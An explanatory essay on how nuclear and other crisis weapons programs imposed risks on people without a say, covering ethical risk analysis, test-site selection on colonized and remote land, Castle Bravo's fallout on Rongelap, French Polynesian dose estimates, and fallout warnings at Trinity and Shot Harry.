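# Risks borne by people other than the decision-makers in crisis technology programs

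## Who decides, who benefits and who is exposed

A crisis technology program is a technical program that a government runs under war or the threat of war, treating speed as a matter of national survival. The atomic bomb projects are the best-known examples. The decision-makers in these programs are the people with the authority to start, stop or change a hazardous activity, and they have seldom been the people it could harm.

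On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Lewis Strauss, one of the officials who had approved the test series, worked in Washington, some 11,000 kilometres away. He chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both made the country's nuclear weapons and oversaw their safety. The people of Rongelap, an atoll about 150 kilometres from the explosion, had no say in the test. Fallout, the radioactive material that returns to the ground after a nuclear explosion, came down on the atoll that day. Lekoj Anjain, who was one year old and lived there, died of leukaemia in 1972, aged 19.

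The nuclear programs of the United States (first test in 1945), the Soviet Union (1949), Britain (1952), France (1960) and China (1964) fit the definition. Germany's V-2 program also fits, since concentration-camp prisoners assembled the ballistic missiles, which Germany fired at London and Antwerp late in the Second World War. Chemical weapons testing is another example, in which several governments exposed their own soldiers to mustard gas or nerve agents. It is less clear that the pattern carries over to artificial intelligence, because the worst harms people fear from AI would also reach the decision-makers.

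### Three roles

The philosophers Hélène Hermansson and Sven Ove Hansson sort the people around a risky decision into three roles: the risk-exposed, the beneficiaries (who gain if the activity goes ahead) and the decision-makers. One person can hold several roles. A mountaineer who picks her own route holds all three, and a physicist who chose to work on the bomb and handles plutonium at his own bench comes fairly close to doing so. Elsewhere in a weapons program, different people hold these roles. A uranium miner is exposed and benefits a little from his wage, but he doesn't decide how much air the company pumps into the shaft. A prisoner on the V-2 assembly line was exposed but had no say and no benefit. A general makes decisions, often from far away, and gains military strength and perhaps reputation.

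*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) turns these roles into a procedure. The analyst identifies the people concerned and assigns them their roles, then divides the roles more finely and looks for ethically problematic combinations. The analyst next considers whether each individual's benefits outweigh her risks, how benefits and risks are distributed across groups, whose rights are at stake and who holds power over whom. The procedure also covers people less directly involved in the decision, such as experts and journalists. This matters here because the experts who advised on radiation safety often worked for the agency that wanted the test. Hansson intends the procedure to supplement the usual estimate of probabilities and severities.

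In *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups*, Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues (2025) applied the method to networks that process transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. They object when a party decides and benefits without being exposed, because this encourages risk-taking and dilutes accountability. They also object when a party is exposed without benefiting or having a say. Only money is at stake in their cases, but there too some people decide while others are exposed. In about half of the 129 projects they surveyed, operators held controls that could freeze users' withdrawals. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, applied Hermansson and Hansson's questions to self-driving cars, including whether the decision-maker benefits from other people's exposure. That question is especially awkward for a weapons agency, because a test that drops fallout on a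 village also produces the data the agency exists to collect.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, thinks that defending a program on the grounds that its total benefit was larger than its total harm settles much less than it seems to, because totals hide how the harm and benefit are distributed. He gives the example of a polluting factory whose economic advantages to the whole Swedish population outweigh its health risks, while the people next door carry all of the health risk and receive a much smaller share of the money. He starts instead from each individual's prima facie right (one that holds unless something overrides it) not to be exposed to risk by others.

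Taken strictly, that right would forbid almost everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007) uses the example of traffic, since anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that a resident dies. The problem is therefore to say when other considerations override the right. Hansson proposes that nobody should face a risk unless it belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Two people who drive past each other's houses, for example, each put the other at risk, and both are better off. He added the word "equitable" because requiring only advantage would permit a society in which a protected upper class lives off the dangerous work of a lower class that does only marginally better than it would outside society altogether.

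The programs differ a good deal under this test. One could at least argue to a rancher in Utah that American bombs defended him too, though he could still ask why the fallout kept coming down on his county. The defense argument is much weaker for a family on Rongelap, whose islands the United States administered as a trust territory, and it is absurd for a camp prisoner.

### When a decision-maker proceeds

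So far the complaint is about fairness. There is also a prediction about conduct, and a single inequality captures it. Let b be the benefit that a decision-maker counts, p the probability of harm and H the size of that harm in the same units. Let s be his cost share, the fraction of the expected harm that he suffers, has to pay for or otherwise counts. He proceeds when

b > s × p × H

Risk analysts usually use "risk" to mean the product p × H. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that usage entered risk analysis only with an American reactor safety study of 1975, so the inequality describes earlier choices in retrospect, and officials in 1945 or 1954 were not working from this calculation.

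Suppose an official counts the benefits of a test as 100, and the test has a 1 in 10 chance of causing harm worth 10,000, so the expected harm is 1,000. If his share of the harm is 5%, he counts it as 50 and goes ahead. If his share is 20%, he counts it as 200 and stops. The break-even share is the benefit he counts divided by the expected harm, b / (p × H), which here is 10%. If 100 is the whole benefit to everyone, the official with the 5% share approves a test whose expected harm is ten times its benefit, because he counts twice as much benefit as harm.

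Economists call the 950 units that he left out an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the decision. Moral hazard occurs when someone takes more risk or less care because he knows that others will bear the loss. The same arithmetic applies to precautions. Suppose waiting a day for the wind to turn costs the program 20 units and cuts the expected harm by 200. At a share of 0.05, the official values that reduction at 10 and fires on schedule. At 0.2, he values it at 40 and waits. Much of the historical argument is about precautions like this one, not about whether to have a bomb at all.

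Personal exposure, meaning the decision-maker's own chance of injury or death from the hazard, can raise s, the weight they give the harm, but whether it makes people more careful in practice is an empirical question. Legal or financial liability raises s if the people exposed can sue and win, which is hard where a government can only be sued with its own consent. A political penalty, such as losing office or a budget, works only if voters or superiors find out, and crisis programs are often secret. Together these can push s above 1. For example, an official whose career would end with one visible accident may count the harm at more than its full size.

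The last is concern for others, and some experimental evidence suggests that it matters. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), a paper on how language models choose between gambles, cites earlier research showing that people are often, though not always, more risk-averse when they decide for someone else than for themselves. I wouldn't rely heavily on this for weapons programs. Someone who chooses for another person considers both that person's gains and her losses, whereas the official who approves a test is mostly thinking about gains to people other than those the test puts at risk.

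Concern also varies with the victim, so giving each group of exposed people its own s is more accurate. An official might weight harm to people near his own cities at 0.2 and harm to people in a distant territory at 0.02. If he moves a test with an expected harm of 1,000 from near the cities to the territory, the harm he counts drops from 200 to 20, but the expected harm is still 1,000.

### What the inequality leaves out

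The largest omission is that many of the people who ran these programs sincerely believed they were saving enough lives to far outweigh the harm, by ending a war sooner or deterring the next one. If b is 5,000 in the example above, the break-even share becomes 5, so an official who counted every victim in full, at a share of 1, would still go ahead. We can therefore infer very little about an official's cost share from his decision to proceed.

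Better evidence comes from narrower choices, such as whether officials skipped precautions that would have taken almost no money or effort, accepted risks for miners or islanders that they refused for their own staff, or hid the danger from the people exposed to it. Even concealment is ambiguous, because an official may sincerely fear panic or enemy intelligence. People who stand to gain from a program also have a motive to overrate its benefits and underrate p, so their beliefs are not wholly independent of their roles.

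The inequality also adds all harm together, regardless of who suffers it. Hansson describes a gas leak in a chemical plant. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who then has a 90 per cent chance of dying, or release the gas over 10,000 neighbours, each of whom then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 10, so a manager who minimises expected deaths sends in the repairman. Hansson holds that a rational person may refuse to impose that risk on one man. In Goodall's milder example, an automated car between a truck and a small car edges towards the small car because a crash with it would be less severe. This improves overall safety but puts the small car's driver at greater risk without the driver's consent. A government that picks a thinly populated test site reasons in the same way. Its choice may well reduce the number of people harmed, but it still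 has to justify that choice to the people who live there.

The inequality also leaves out rivals. If another country will build the weapon anyway, stopping may not remove the danger. This matters most for a shared catastrophic risk, whose harm would fall on everyone, including the decision-makers and their rivals. It is also central to the dispute over whether such a risk would restrain a race to build AI.

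### Doses, delay and proof

For most of the programs, H means injury from radiation. The physical dose is the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of the body, measured in grays (one joule per kilogram). Some types of radiation do more damage than others at the same dose, so the sievert weights the dose for its biological effect. One gray of gamma rays counts as 1 sievert, while one gray of alpha particles, which irradiate uranium miners' lungs, counts as 20 under the standard weighting. Older American records use the rad, which is 0.01 gray, and the rem, which is 0.01 sievert.

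The average person receives about 0.0024 sievert (0.24 rem) a year from natural sources. A dose of around 4 gray to the whole body within a short time kills roughly half of untreated people. The disputed region lies between these two levels. In a 1996 statement that Hansson quotes, the Health Physics Society, an American body of radiation-safety specialists, said nobody should put numbers on the risk below 5 rem in one year or 10 rem over a lifetime, beyond natural background. Below those doses, it said, "zero health effects is the most likely outcome".

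High doses of radiation make people ill within days or weeks, and the cause is rarely in doubt. Cancer takes longer to appear. Among the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, extra leukaemias appeared within a few years, while extra solid tumours began to appear after about a decade and continued for the rest of the survivors' lives. By the time solid tumours appear, the official who approved the exposure has usually left the post.

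A radiation-induced cancer looks like any other cancer. Hansson illustrates the difficulty of identifying victims with three imaginary chemicals, each of which reaches 1,000 people and gives five of them cancer. The first causes a liver cancer that hardly anyone otherwise gets, so doctors can identify the five victims. The second raises the leukaemia rate from 1.0 to 1.5 per cent, so 15 people get leukaemia instead of the expected 10, and doctors cannot tell which five cases the chemical caused. The third raises the lung cancer rate from 10.0 to 10.5 per cent, and the five extra cases are lost among the 100 expected ones.

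In a group of only 1,000 people with a true average of 10 leukaemia cases, chance alone would produce 15 or more about one time in twelve, so Hansson is generous in counting the excess as statistically detectable. Chance would produce 105 or more lung cancers about one time in three. The smaller the exposed community, the harder it is to demonstrate harm from a common cancer, which is an uncomfortable consequence of putting hazards where few people live. Rongelap had fewer than a hundred people on it in March 1954.

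Studying a larger population makes small risks easier to detect, but only up to a point. As a rule of thumb, Hansson says, epidemiologists can reliably detect an increase only if it adds about 10 per cent to the existing rate. For diseases that kill around one person in ten, an exposure could therefore kill one person in a hundred without even the most sensitive studies detecting it. Most proposed limits for a negligible risk of death lie between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. Hansson therefore rejects the view, which he finds in the Health Physics Society's statement, that undetectable effects need not concern anyone.

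The difficulty of proving cause can reduce the share of the cost that decision-makers bear. If the 15 leukaemia patients sue in a court that asks whether the exposure more likely than not caused the illness, all 15 will lose, because the probability for each is one in three. Whoever approved the exposure then pays nothing, even though the chemical made five of the patients ill.

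## How nuclear test sites were chosen on colonized and remote land

The choice of a site for atmospheric nuclear tests largely determines who will live under the fallout. Planners in all five early nuclear states looked for similar sites, with few people nearby, firm government control of the land, predictable weather, and a harbour, airfield or road good enough to bring in the equipment. Colonies and trust territories often offered both a small population and firm control, so it is hard to tell from the choice of site alone whether planners picked them because few people lived there or because those people couldn't refuse.

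### Bikini

In October 1945 Admiral Ernest King, the head of the US Navy, proposed exploding atomic bombs against surplus and captured warships, and suggested the Caroline Islands as a site. His letter is in the National Security Archive's *Operation Crossroads 70 Years Later* (2016), a collection of declassified records. The Navy needed a sheltered lagoon that was under American control, far from large populations, and able to hold about 95 target ships. According to another document in the Archive, the site also had to be within 1,000 miles of a bomber base. Bikini, which the United States had taken from Japan in 1944, met these conditions. The Department of Energy's *Battlefield of the Cold War*, the official history of the Nevada Test Site, lists Bikini's drawbacks as its distance from America, humidity that caused problems for the cameras and electronics, and the people living there.

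Between 162 and 167 people lived on Bikini Atoll, depending on the count. *Nuclear Conquistadors* (Jacobs, 2013) quotes a private explanation by Admiral William Blandy, who commanded the tests there. Blandy wanted a local population that was "small and co-operative", so that the Navy could move it with little trouble. The word "co-operative" may suggest that he wanted people with little power to refuse, but he could also have preferred people who would leave quietly only because the atoll had to be empty before the blast.

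The dates make it hard to accept the Navy's later portrayal of the move as the islanders' own decision. Navy planners had settled on Bikini by December 1945, according to the National Security Archive, and President Truman approved the tests on 10 January 1946. In late January the Navy arranged for survey ships to chart the lagoon. Commodore Ben Wyatt, the military governor, first asked the Bikinians to give up their atoll for the good of mankind on 10 February, when he gathered them after church and compared them to the children of Israel. Jacobs reports that the participants acted out the exchange eight times for the cameras.

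The choice of Bikini may well have stayed formally open until the islanders agreed. *Bikini Overture*, a chapter of the official report on the tests, dates the final choice to February and describes nine of the eleven family heads picking Rongerik Atoll as their new home. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Operation Crossroads* reports that 165 islanders voted to leave temporarily. But although the islanders had a say in where they went, they had little or none in whether they left. The same official chapter calls Wyatt's message an order to evacuate. Wyatt reported at the time that the Bikinian leader, Juda, had agreed at once and proudly, but years later he said that the islanders had first held a meeting. One islander recalled, "we didn't feel we had any other choice but to obey the Americans".

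The Navy moved the Bikini islanders to Rongerik on 7 March. The atoll was too small and barren to feed them, and within months they were going hungry. After a stay on Kwajalein they moved to Kili, an island about 400 miles south of Bikini. American officials let some of them return to Bikini around 1970, but removed them again in 1978 because the officials had badly underestimated how much contaminated coconut the islanders would eat.

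### Larger bombs in the same islands

American officials already had advice on how far a test should be from where people lived. After Trinity, the first atomic explosion, in New Mexico in July 1945, the project's chief medical officer, Stafford Warren, found potentially very dangerous dust over a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He advised holding any similar test at a site with nobody living within 150 miles (240 kilometres), if possible. Makhijani (2025), in *The Legacy of U.S. Nuclear Testing in the Marshall Islands*, points out that Rongelap was too close to Bikini, the test site, from the start. He puts the distance at 180 kilometres, though the nearest edge of Rongelap atoll is only about 150 kilometres away. Greenpeace paid for his study, but the Department of Energy's history quotes the same advice from Warren. The Navy moved the people of Rongelap away for the 1946 tests,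 which used bombs about the size of Trinity's, and took them home afterwards.

Before the next series, in 1948, the State Department feared that more tests in the Marshalls would draw foreign criticism. The United States now held the islands as trustee for the United Nations and had agreed to protect the inhabitants' health and land. But General Eisenhower argued against returning to New Mexico because a test site there would frighten the public, and Truman opposed tests anywhere on the American mainland. The planners therefore compared two Pacific atolls, Kwajalein and Enewetak. They chose Enewetak, perhaps mainly because they would have to move only 142 people, a fifth as many as at Kwajalein. TIME wrote that the winds there would carry radioactive particles "harmlessly out over open seas".

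In an April 1948 Navy assessment, Rear Admiral William Parsons set out three weather requirements for a test site: frequent suitable weather, winds that could not carry contamination to unintended places, and forecasts of proven accuracy. He concluded that the Marshall Islands mostly failed to meet them. Only three bombs had gone off there by then, and testing continued for another ten years. In April 1953, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Bikini Atoll Added to Atomic Proving Ground in Pacific* announced that the growing program also needed Bikini again.

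### Nevada

Meanwhile, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was looking for a test site in the continental United States. Howard Hutchinson, a Navy meteorologist, reported that winds and currents along the Carolina coast would carry fallout out to sea. Sumner Pike, the commission's acting chairman, objected that almost all the useful land there was "inhabited and improved" and that many people would have to move. In March 1949 the commission decided not to pursue a continental site unless a national emergency arose. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that August, and the Korean War began in June 1950.

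The Atomic Energy Commission's *Report by the Director of Military Application*, from December 1950, shows how officials made the final choice of Nevada. They wanted flat government land with good transport, a short trip from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They thought being close to Los Alamos might outweigh a site's shortcomings. To compare radiation hazards, they counted the people in a 90-degree wedge extending 125 miles downwind of each candidate site. An earlier count had given about 4,100 people in Nevada, over 15,000 at White Sands in New Mexico and over 350,000 at Dugway in Utah, which is close to Salt Lake City.

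The commission consulted none of the 4,100 people. Its officials told selected politicians about the site two or three hours before the public announcement in January 1951. They recognised one legitimate property owner on the site, a rancher with a grazing lease, and did not count the Western Shoshone, who claim the land under an 1863 treaty.

### The other nuclear states

Lavrenti Beria, Stalin's secret police chief, chose the Soviet site on the Kazakh steppe in 1947. The often-quoted claim that he called it "uninhabited" is weakly supported, since Jacobs says only that he "is said to" have favoured it for that reason. About 20,000 people lived in villages near the site and more than 100,000 in the city of Semipalatinsk, some 140 kilometres downwind. At the first test, in 1949, the wind shifted and the cloud passed over the villages. Kazakhstan's government has since stated that officials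 left forty people in the village of Karaul during the 1953 hydrogen bomb test to study the effects of radiation on them.

Britain used the South Australian desert with the consent of the Australian government but not of the Aboriginal people who lived and travelled there. An Australian Royal Commission that examined the records in 1984 and 1985 found that the British had fired the first bomb at Emu Field, in October 1953, in wind conditions that their own earlier study had shown would produce unacceptable fallout. The firing criteria took no account of the people downwind at Wallatinna and Welbourn Hill. At Maralinga, which replaced Emu Field, a single patrol officer, Walter MacDougall, had to look after Aboriginal people across an enormous area. The commission's report reproduces a 1956 letter in which Alan Butement, the chief scientist of the Department of Supply, complained that MacDougall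 was putting "a handful of natives" before the British Commonwealth.

Britain wanted a more remote site for testing its hydrogen bombs. In 1955 it asked New Zealand for the use of the Kermadec Islands, where hardly anyone lived except the staff of a weather station, but Prime Minister Sidney Holland refused. Britain instead used Malden Island and Christmas Island in the central Pacific. Christmas Island was part of Britain's Gilbert and Ellice Islands colony, which had no elected government that could refuse. Several hundred Gilbertese lived and worked on the island's coconut plantations.

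France began testing nuclear weapons in Algeria, at Reggane, an oasis settlement in the Sahara. In November 1959 the UN General Assembly asked France to refrain from testing there, but France exploded its first bomb three months later. After four above-ground tests, it moved underground at In Ekker, where the Béryl test leaked radioactive material into the air in 1962. Algeria became independent that year, so France needed a new site. In February 1964 a small standing committee of French Polynesia's assembly ceded the atolls of Moruroa and Fangataufa to the French state without payment or a vote by the full assembly.

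In China, Soviet advisers first proposed a site near the town of Dunhuang in Gansu province. Chinese histories of the program credit General Zhang Yunyu with rejecting it, partly because it was too close to the town, and with finding the site near Lop Nor in Xinjiang. The move put more desert around the explosions, but it also took them from the edge of a largely Han Chinese province to a region where most people were Uyghurs. The move alone therefore doesn't show whether planners chose the site for its remoteness or because of who lived there.

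### How much each site received

The figures for the Marshall Islands come from Makhijani, and the test counts for Semipalatinsk come from Jacobs. The other yields are rounded from the list that the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation published in 2000. One megaton equals a million tons of TNT.

| Site | Tested by | Years | Tests in the open (all tests) | Yield in the open, megatons |
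|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bikini and Enewetak | United States | 1946–58 | 67 (67) | 108.5 |
| Nevada | United States | 1951–92 | about 100 (928) | about 1 |
| Johnston and Christmas Islands | United States | 1958–62 | 36 (36) | 44 |
| Semipalatinsk | Soviet Union | 1949–89 | 118 (456) | 7 |
| Novaya Zemlya | Soviet Union | 1955–90 | about 90 (130) | 240 |
| Emu Field | Britain | 1953 | 2 (2) | 0.02 |
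| Maralinga | Britain | 1956–57 | 7 (7) | 0.06 |
| Malden and Christmas Islands | Britain | 1957–58 | 9 (9) | 8 |
| Reggane and In Ekker | France | 1960–66 | 4 (17) | 0.07 |
| Moruroa and Fangataufa | France | 1966–96 | 46 (193) | 10 |
| Lop Nor | China | 1964–96 | 22 (45) | 21 |

The tests in the Marshall Islands released more than a hundred times the explosive power of all the open-air tests in Nevada. Published totals for "the Pacific" differ because some cover only the Marshalls, with 67 tests and 108.5 megatons, while others add the American tests at Johnston and Christmas Islands, for a total of about 153 megatons. Counts of tests also vary by a few because some lists leave out explosions with no nuclear yield.

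### Castle Bravo and Rongelap

Bravo, on 1 March 1954, was the first American test of a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could deliver. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it reached 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing. Instead, fast neutrons from the explosion broke it up and released tritium, which fed the fusion reaction.

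The error in predicting Bravo's yield only partly explains what followed. Even at the predicted 6 megatons, Bravo would have been nearly 300 times as powerful as the 1946 bombs, for which the Navy had moved the people of Rongelap. This time the task force left them at home, outside the danger zone it had drawn, and didn't tell them about the test. The night before, forecasters reported that the winds had become less favourable and were blowing towards Rongelap at around 20,000 feet, but the commanders went ahead with the test.

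A white powder began to fall on Rongelap about five hours after the explosion. American servicemen at a weather station on Rongerik, further east, were also under the cloud, and the task force evacuated them on 2 March. According to most official accounts, it evacuated the people of Rongelap on 3 March, some 50 hours after the explosion, though Jacobs gives 4 March. The crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, sailed home with radiation sickness.

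The dose rate from fallout drops roughly in proportion to t^−1.2, where t is the time since the explosion, so it falls about tenfold each time t increases sevenfold. If the fallout arrived all at once at five hours, someone who left at ten hours would have received about a third of the external dose of someone who stayed until fifty, and someone who left at thirty hours, around when the Americans did, about four-fifths. Taking the islanders off a day earlier would therefore have helped only modestly, while moving them beforehand would have prevented nearly all of the dose.

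American doctors estimated that people on Rongelap received a whole-body dose of about 1.75 gray, a little under half the dose that kills half of untreated people. Their estimate for Utrik, a more distant atoll, was about 0.14 gray. Many of the Rongelap people vomited, lost hair and developed burns where fallout had stuck to their skin. Radioactive iodine in food and water also damaged their thyroids. Later estimates of the average thyroid dose on Rongelap are around 10 gray for adults and several times more for small children, most of whom developed thyroid nodules.

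Fallout from the tests also reached atolls that the United States still doesn't recognise as seriously exposed. Makhijani calculates that thyroid doses on the supposedly low-exposure atolls averaged 0.27 gray, more than the people of Pripyat received before their evacuation from the Chernobyl area. American government scientists have estimated between 170 and 500 extra cancers among the Marshallese, yet the government offers cancer screening to the people of only three atolls.

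Within about a week of Bravo, American doctors had begun treating and studying the evacuees under the name Project 4.1. Many Marshallese came to believe that the exposure itself had been an experiment. In 1995, after reviewing declassified records, the US Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments reported that it had found no evidence for this. But the scientists' interest in the data is well documented. In January 1956 Merril Eisenbud, who ran an AEC health laboratory, argued to one of the agency's advisory committees for measuring how much radioactivity people took up on Utrik, which he called the most contaminated inhabited place in the world. He said that although the islanders did not live as "civilized people" do, they were more like "us" than mice were. Jacobs and Makhijani quote the remark in slightly different words, but with the same meaning.

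In 1957 the United States declared Rongelap safe and returned its people, warning them about where to fish and what not to eat. Doctors at Brookhaven, the government laboratory that ran the medical follow-up, wrote soon afterwards that the islanders' life there would yield "most valuable ecological radiation data on human beings". The islanders depended on local food and couldn't follow the warnings. As more of them fell ill, they asked the United States to move them again, and it refused. They left in 1985 on a Greenpeace ship.

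### New estimates for French Polynesia

In Polynesia, the dispute has been over how much radiation residents received. France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere there until 1974, and the official dose estimates, published by the French atomic energy agency in 2006, were low enough to exclude most residents from compensation. *Radiation Exposures and Compensation of Victims of French Atmospheric Nuclear Tests in Polynesia* (Sébastien Philippe, Sonya Schoenberger and Nabil Ahmed, 2022) re-estimates the doses using military documents declassified in 2013 and computer models of how the clouds moved. It concludes that the official maximum doses for the most important tests could be too low by a factor of 2 to 10.

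The Centaure test, fired at Moruroa on 17 July 1974, accounts for much of the difference in the number of people affected. Its cloud did not rise as high as the planners expected, met different winds and reached Tahiti, where most Polynesians lived, about two days later. The authorities gave no warning. Philippe and his co-authors estimate that about 110,000 people, around 90 per cent of the territory's population, could have received more than 1 millisievert in a year, the threshold for compensation.

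That legal threshold is less than half the radiation dose the average person receives from natural sources in a year. *Assessment of Thyroid Cancer Risk Associated With Radiation Dose From Nuclear Tests in French Polynesia* (Florent de Vathaire and colleagues, 2023) attributed only about 2 per cent of the territory's thyroid cancers to the tests. Many people can qualify for compensation even though the tests caused only a small share of their cancers.

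### Colonialism or a count of heads?

Jacobs makes a strong version of the nuclear colonialism charge. He argues that in all five states, the presence of a small, politically marginal group drove the choice of site more than scientific or military requirements did, and that the group always differed in race, ethnicity or religion from those in power. The rival explanation is that planners wanted to expose as few people as possible, and that remote, thinly populated places tend to belong to people with little political power.

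The two explanations for choosing colonized land differ over whether planners weighed everyone's harm equally. A planner who did would pick the site with the smallest expected total harm. A planner who discounted harm to colonized people might prefer their territory even when the expected harm there was larger. Both might choose the same atoll, but the first should count its residents carefully and protect them as he would anyone else, while the second has less reason to do either.

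Planners plainly made some choices by population, picking Enewetak over Kwajalein and Nevada over Dugway because fewer people lived there. Nevada also fits poorly with Jacobs's "invariably". Shoshone and Paiute people lived under the fallout, but so did many white ranchers and townspeople who were citizens and could vote. Most of these white residents were Mormons and could be called a religious minority, but defining the term that broadly makes the claim difficult to refute.

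In the memorandum recommending Nevada, the Atomic Energy Commission said it still needed Enewetak for tests whose hazards might be "beyond the limits acceptable in the United States". The full sentence makes this phrase weaker evidence that the commission valued islanders' lives less, because in it the commission asked for a "very remote" site and named Amchitka, an Alaskan island, alongside Enewetak. The commission may have wanted only to expose fewer people, though Alaska was not yet a state and, like Enewetak, had no vote in Congress.

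The Kermadec episode suggests that politics shaped the choice of site. British planners first asked for the Kermadec Islands, which had almost no inhabitants, as the rival explanation predicts. They ended up on Christmas Island because New Zealand, which governed the Kermadecs, could refuse and a colony couldn't. This could have happened even if nobody in London valued Gilbertese lives less than others.

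The rival explanation, that planners were minimising exposure, is hardest to reconcile with Rongelap in 1954. The planners had already chosen the site and had only to decide whether to move a few dozen families before an explosion vastly larger than those for which the Navy had moved them eight years earlier. Moving them would have required so little effort that a planner who was minimising exposure would have done it. Overconfidence in the forecast may explain part of the failure, but Parsons had warned in 1948 that forecasts in the Marshalls were not reliable enough. The explanation is also doubtful for Emu Field, because officials who left the people of Wallatinna out of their firing criteria cannot have been minimising the number exposed there.

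## Fallout on nearby communities and what officials told them

Fallout exposed people downwind of a nuclear test mainly through radioactive dust on the ground, which irradiated them from outside the body, and through contaminated milk and other food, which irradiated them from inside. American safety officials in the 1950s monitored the dust closely but hardly checked the milk, and they reassured residents based on the dust readings.

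### From the cloud to the thyroid

A nuclear explosion near the ground vaporises soil and, if the bomb stands on a steel tower, the tower too. As the fireball rises and cools, fission products, the radioactive fragments of split atoms, condense onto this material. The cloud stops rising after about ten minutes and drifts with the wind. Coarse grains fall within hours, while fine ones can travel for days. Winds often blow in different directions at different heights, so an error in the forecast for one layer of air can leave a town under part of the cloud.

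Rain can also wash the particles down in one place. In the early 1950s Eugene Zuckert, one of the five heads of the AEC, asked what would happen if it rained over a populated area close to a test. John Bugher, the AEC's director of biology and medicine, replied that heavy rain within three hours of the explosion could bring down enough fallout to produce many roentgens per hour. (A roentgen of gamma rays gives the body a dose of roughly one rad.) He thought officials could evacuate a small area in time but could only tell people in Salt Lake City to stay indoors.

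Monitors measured gamma rays from the dust in seconds with a meter held about a metre above the ground. Contamination reaches people more slowly through milk. Time's *Radiation Fallout in Utah* traced it from grass to cows, to milk and to the children who drink it. A cow grazes a wide area every day, so it collects iodine-131 from far more ground than any person touches. The child's thyroid then absorbs the iodine from the blood. A one-year-old's thyroid weighs about 2 grams and an adult's about 20, so the same intake gives the child roughly ten times the dose. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so a dairy can remove most of the danger by turning the milk into cheese and storing it for a few weeks.

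External radiation readings are a poor guide to contamination in milk. Some of the best evidence comes from *Protective and Remedial Measures Taken Following Three Incidents of Fallout*, by an AEC safety official, Dunning (1968). After an underground test leaked in 1964, external readings in a study of dairy farms never rose above natural background, yet milk there contained up to 420 picocuries of iodine-131 per litre. On one farm, the iodine deposited at two spots 200 yards apart differed by a factor of seven. Dunning used these findings to criticize scientists who were estimating doses from milk in the 1950s using old gamma readings. He complained that one of them had relied on readings taken outside a bar in town, miles from the pasture. The same objection applies to the AEC's own assurances, which rested on the same kind of reading.

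### Trinity

For the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, Major T. O. Palmer waited north of the site with about 160 soldiers and enough vehicles to evacuate nearby ranches and towns. The project's doctors had set the threshold for evacuation at 75 roentgens over two weeks, a little under half the dose that later made many people ill on Rongelap. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, disliked evacuation planning because it threatened secrecy. James Nolan, one of the doctors, recalled that when he brought Groves the safety plan, Groves asked whether he was some kind of "Hearst propagandist", a reference to the newspaper owner.

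The cloud moved north-east, and monitors followed it by car. About 20 miles from the tower, they measured around 20 roentgens an hour in a gorge they called Hot Canyon, where they believed nobody lived. The next day, two doctors found an elderly couple named Ratliff living nearby with their grandson. By then the radiation had fallen steeply, and the doctors judged that the family's total exposure would stay below the evacuation level. They did not evacuate the family or anyone elsewhere.

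After the Trinity explosion, nobody tested the milk, or the rainwater that ranch families collected from their roofs. Later research did little to make up for the missing data. *The Public Health Crisis Conceptual Model*, a study of Trinity, draws on a bibliography of 447 technical reports on fallout, only 17 of which mention New Mexico in their title or location.

The fallout also spread well beyond New Mexico. In *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests* (2026, first released in 2023), Philippe, Alzner and colleagues combined historical weather data with a model of how particles drift and settle, and calculated that Trinity's fallout reached 46 states within ten days. In ten reruns with slightly different weather data, six gave 46 states and four gave 45. There is also physical evidence. In 1945, Kodak traced spots on its X-ray film to contaminated cardboard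 from mills in Indiana and Iowa.

### Shot Harry, 19 May 1953

Harry was a 32-kiloton bomb on a 300-foot tower at the Nevada Test Site. Officials accepted a three-day delay for safety while an advisory panel waited for a wind that would take the cloud over thinly populated land. They fired the bomb at 5.05 in the morning. *Radiological Safety Operation* (Collison, 1953), the Army's safety report on that year's tests, includes a log of what followed and an account by Frank Butrico, the monitor in St George, a Utah town of about 4,500 people some 140 miles from the test site.

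At 5.45 the control point told two mobile teams to wait while staff worked out the effect of a wind shift. By 6.20 the reading at Groom Mine, about 30 miles from the explosion, was 140 milliroentgens an hour, and officials told the few residents to stay indoors. At 7.30 they gave the same instruction to Mesquite and Bunkerville, two Nevada towns on the way to St George, and withdrew it at 8.15. In St George they only set up a roadblock, where Butrico and three AEC men checked cars and sent about one in five to be washed.

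Fallout began to reach St George at 8.45. The men at the roadblock noticed higher readings but at first thought the cars were just dirtier. By 9.10 they were measuring 300 milliroentgens an hour inside and outside the cars, and Butrico drove to the local college, where an automatic recorder confirmed that fallout was coming down. At 9.25 staff at the control point told him to get people under cover. He told the sheriff, who called a radio station in Cedar City, and the schools kept pupils indoors at break. Butrico wrote that most of the town was indoors by 9.40.

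The log shows the warning moving remarkably fast for a message that went through a sheriff and a radio station in another town. *Atmospheric Atomic Testing in Nevada, Shot Harry, and the Agency of Nature* (Rice, 2023) describes allegations that an AEC report falsified the warning's timing and effectiveness, so the logged times are less certain than they look.

The reading peaked at 320 milliroentgens an hour shortly after ten, although a second team with clean instruments measured 220. Officials let people out at about 11.25, around the time the schools broke for lunch. About 200 cars were waiting at the roadblock, and Butrico let them go earlier than he had planned because the drivers were getting annoyed.

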